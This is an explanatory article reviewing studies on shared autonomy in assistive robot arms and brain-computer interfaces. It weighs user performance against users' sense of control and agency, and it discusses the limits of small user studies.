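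A test of calibration would include wrong inferences at a known rate and record how often people let the robot continue after correct and wrong inferences. Suppose the robot infers the right goal nine times in ten, and people using either of two designs let go of the joystick in 90 per cent of the correct attempts. In the wrong attempts, they let go 10 per cent of the time with the first design and 85 per cent with the second. Reliance is far worse with the second design, but a study that measured only effort would rank it higher because people let go in 89.5 per cent of all attempts, compared with 82 per cent for the first.

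## How much control people want to keep

A person can trust a robot arm completely and still want to steer it. Designers of shared autonomy disagree about whether a robot that helps someone fetch a cup of tea, for example, should make the task as quick and untiring as possible or protect the person's sense of having fetched the tea themselves.

One argument for putting performance ahead of control is that direct control can be hard. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a man with access to a robot arm that had no autonomous functions. He said he would need about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. The researchers' feeding robot took a minute and a half. A robot that does nearly everything may give this man more independence, because he would no longer need a caregiver at every meal.

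The case for control is that doing something oneself has value even when it is slower. Another participant in the same research described the importance of "every little thing that I can do on my own". The *SAPS* user with quadriplegia ranked teleoperation first even though shared control was faster, and able-bodied people in Javdani and colleagues' feeding study ranked teleoperation above blending on average. People may stop using a robot that takes away the feeling of doing things themselves, even if it performs well.

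### Less effort without more satisfaction

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of a wheelchair-type robot arm with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same study. The participants were 41 years old on average and had lived with their injuries for nearly 17 years. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group commanded every movement and rotation of the gripper, while the other clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm picked it up by itself.

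Over three weekly sessions of one to two hours, both groups fetched six everyday objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. They then rated the arm's effect on their lives from −3 to +3.

| | Autonomous | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.19 |

The autonomous group needed far fewer commands but was no more satisfied. In interviews, people said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also liked being in charge. The study is weak evidence that people prefer manual control, because the two groups contained different people and the difference between their average scores was small relative to the standard deviation of 0.67 within the autonomous group. The autonomous group also scored slightly higher on self-esteem.

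People who needed more clicks were much less satisfied with the autonomous arm (a correlation of −0.90). In the manual group, the correlation was only −0.30 and not significant. People may forgive their own clumsiness more easily than a robot's, but with so few participants, one more could change the correlations a lot.

The manual group also got faster each week, and by the end the two groups took about the same time overall. *Clinical Activities*, a page by the University of Central Florida's Assistive Robotics Lab, which ran the study, reports that times were similar for the easy shelf but that the autonomous group was significantly faster at the hard one.

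### Letting people tune the help

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people adjust the assistance themselves. Their robot blended its command with the joystick's, and its share α depended on its confidence *c* about the person's goal. The share was zero below a confidence of θ₁, reached a ceiling of θ₃ at θ₂, and followed a straight line in between:

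α = θ₃ × (*c* − θ₁) / (θ₂ − θ₁).

When someone said "more", an operator lowered both thresholds and raised the ceiling, at first by 0.1 each. Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7 and the ceiling is 0.6. At a confidence of 0.5, the robot's share is 0.30. After one "more", the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.6, the ceiling is 0.7, and the share at the same confidence is 0.53.

Seventeen people took part, four of them with spinal cord injuries. They tried teleoperation and three preset levels of assistance, then asked for changes until they were satisfied, once for a grasping task and once for a scooping task. In 7 of the 34 rounds, people settled on a level that was clearly slower for them than the maximum preset, and in 14 their choice required more switching between joystick modes. They had already tried the maximum, so they knew a faster or easier setting existed. In 27 rounds, though, their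 choice was not clearly slower, so people usually gave up little or no speed.

In the second round of tuning, the injured participants increased the assistance and the uninjured ones reduced it, although this made them slower. Experiments with able-bodied volunteers may therefore underestimate how much help disabled people want. The study had only four injured participants, all men, which is too few to establish what disabled users prefer, but the result is a reason to test more of them.

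### Which decisions to hand over

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a robot that fed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments and carried out all the movements itself. In the low-autonomy version, the person chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, how it should approach the mouth, and when. Three other versions each automated one of these decisions. The researchers also showed each of those three versions making a deliberate error and recovering on the second try. Eight more people with mobility impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot.

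Ratings did not differ significantly between the levels of autonomy. People found the low-autonomy version more tiring than a fully autonomous one they had used earlier, but automating a single decision didn't noticeably reduce the effort. This may be because someone who still has to answer two questions per bite can't stop paying attention.

The comments are more informative than the ratings. One man wanted to give a single command and leave everything but the robot's speed to the robot. Another wanted the robot to act on its own until something went wrong, and then ask him how to proceed. Both men would have been hard to place on a scale from manual to autonomous, because they wanted control over particular decisions.

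The six participants with the most severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort, and on the average of all the questions about autonomy. They may have liked every version of the robot better than the other participants did, rather than wanting more autonomy, since the study found no significant interaction between mobility and autonomy level.

Jonnavittula and colleagues cite the feeding study and Gopinath and colleagues' tuning study as showing that disabled adults prefer shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full human control. Neither study supports such a broad claim, because the feeding study had no teleoperation condition and the tuning study had no fully autonomous one.

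### The sense of agency

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. According to one common theory, people compare the result they expect from an action with the actual result, and a noticeable mismatch weakens the feeling.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured how much in control 24 people felt when sharing control of a robot arm. More than half of them were aged 18 to 24. Participants steered the arm towards a can while the robot mixed in its own direction. The robot's share, α, was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants did not know the value. After each of these grasps, they rated four statements, such as whether the arm had moved as if it obeyed their will.

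Agency scores fell as the robot's share of control rose. The robot always had the right target, so wrong guesses can't explain the drop. People also kept control of the speed, and the arm moved only while they used the joystick. Scores were higher when the arm took a longer path (a correlation of 0.52), but the robot's share affected both, so this doesn't show that an efficient path reduces agency by itself. Some people reached the can almost directly when the robot had a large share and still gave agency scores above the neutral point.

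Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate part of this feeling from the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement. If the person and the robot command the same speed at right angles to each other, the arm moves 45 degrees away from the person's direction when α is 0.5 and 72 degrees away when α is 0.75. If they command the same direction, the angle is zero at any α. A robot could therefore help a lot when its direction matches the person's and less when it doesn't, although nobody has yet tested whether controlling this angle preserves agency.

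In a second part of the study, participants could turn a dial to set α. The dial started at 0.5, and its average position stayed at or near 0.5 in 54 per cent of 192 grasps. It was around 1 in 20 per cent and at 0 in 5 per cent. In two-thirds of grasps, participants did not turn the dial during the movement. They may have liked an equal share of control, but they may also have been too busy steering to adjust the dial. The designer's starting value may therefore decide the level of help for many tasks.

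### Help that makes people feel more in control

More help doesn't always weaken the feeling of control. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot that offered help according to the operator's emotional state, which it estimated from facial video, heart signals and arm movements. If the combined probability of fatigue, frustration, stress and sadness stayed above a threshold for one second, the robot took over one of its arms for part of the task while the person kept control of the other.

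Thirty people were split into three groups of ten. One group got no help, one got help triggered by the geometry of the task, and one got help triggered by emotion. All thirty later watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt, where "productive" meant focused or happy.

| | No help | Triggered by geometry | Triggered by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive states | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
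| Negative states | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Feeling of overall control (0–10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Mental workload, first task (0–10) | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Average completion of the hardest task | 53% | 57% | 40% |

The group with emotion-triggered help felt most in control, but it completed the least of the hardest task and was slightly less satisfied overall than the group with geometry-triggered help. People can be focused because they are struggling, so a higher share of "productive" states doesn't necessarily mean the help worked.

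The robot's estimates of people's emotions matched their own labels only 25.9 per cent of the time. The other models in the comparison did worse, but such a low match rate makes it doubtful that the robot's reading of emotions caused the benefit. A fourth group that received help at random times would have tested this. Liang and colleagues report the questionnaire results without significance tests, and with only ten people per group, the differences could easily be due to who was in each group.

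Brain-computer interfaces show more clearly how help can increase what a person can do. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, decoded movement intentions from scalp electrodes. An AI copilot used a camera to infer the goal and help complete the movement. Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down, according to ScienceBlog. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the copilot helped people without paralysis reach targets with a cursor 2.1 times as fast, and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. That participant could not move blocks with a robot arm without the copilot, but succeeded 93 per cent of the time with it.

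These figures measure performance, not how much the participant felt the movement was their own. Still, someone who can't complete a task alone gives up little control over its outcome by accepting help. People may want to keep more control in leisure activities. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* describes a man with tetraplegia who used a brain implant to fly a virtual quadcopter, the ability he most wanted restored. An autopilot could fly the course for him, but he wanted to fly it himself.

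### What could reconcile the findings

The same person can reasonably choose manual control for one task and autonomy for another. Suppose someone accepts up to 20 extra seconds to do a task themselves. They would do an easy grasp by hand if it takes 30 seconds that way and 25 with the robot, but would let the robot do a hard grasp that takes 90 seconds by hand and 30 with the robot. If the robot fails in 30 per cent of hard grasps and each failure adds 150 seconds, its average rises to 75 seconds. Manual control is then only 15 seconds slower, so they would do the hard grasp by hand too.

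The effect of task difficulty fits this pattern. In Kim and colleagues' study, autonomy saved participants time only on the hard shelf. *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control* likewise found semi-autonomous control significantly faster for tasks that needed fine motion, such as turning a knob.

People's tolerance for robot errors depends on where in the task they happen. Participants in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study said they would tolerate failures in about 30 per cent of the robot's attempts to pick up food, but only 25 per cent of its attempts to bring the food to their mouth.

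Fatigue and disability both make manual control take more effort. Someone who enjoys steering the robot for the first bite may want it to handle the twentieth. Aman Behal, a researcher on Kim and colleagues' study, told the University of Central Florida's news service that automatic control may suit patients with advanced disease and less mobility, even though it was unpopular in the pilot.

A robot could look for signs that a person needs more help. In a pilot study of eight people with spinal cord injuries and twelve without, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, identified measures of steering that tracked how hard people found a task. These measures also differed between the two groups and between control devices, so a robot would need to learn what is normal for each user. When it detects signs of difficulty, it should offer more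 help instead of imposing it, because someone enjoying a challenge may show the same signs.

Letting people set how much control they keep accommodates all these differences, but they may leave the setting untouched even when they are able to use it, as Collier and colleagues found with their dial. It would probably work better to let people choose before a task, save their choice, and offer separate settings for things like speed and timing.

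### What ten people can show

Small studies are normal in this field. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no formal user study. The rest had a median of 10 participants. Some small studies used experts who are hard to recruit, such as surgeons.

A study with ten participants can reveal a serious usability problem but is seldom large enough to measure a preference. Suppose 70 per cent of all users prefer manual control and a study asks ten of them. At least nine must choose the same option for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the chance of nine or more choosing manual control is only 15 per cent. The study will usually miss a preference held by a large majority, so "no significant difference" in a study this small does not mean that people have no preference.

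Combining small studies would help, but the field has no common benchmark, and many papers use measures designed for their own task. The most common questionnaire that Hagenow and colleagues found, the NASA Task Load Index, measures workload. It can show that a robot saved effort, but not whether the person still felt they were doing the task.

### Months of daily use

A study lasting an hour can show whether people notice the robot's help, how it affects their sense of agency, and which setting they choose that day. But it compares a finished robot with a person who is still learning. Kim and colleagues' manual users were still improving in their third session, so a single session would have made manual control look worse than it was. Longer use could also favour autonomy, because steering may become tedious when people have to do it before every meal.

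Short studies cannot show whether people will keep using a robot, how their choices change as an illness progresses, or whether they lose skill by steering less. Researchers have to leave the robot in someone's home to find out.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes how a man with paralysis from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a progressive nerve disease, used a brain implant for speech and cursor control at home for nearly two years. He used it for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. The study involved one person and no robot arm, but long-term home use of an assistive arm could produce a similar record of which level of help its owner chose for each task, when they changed it, and on which days they left the arm switched off.
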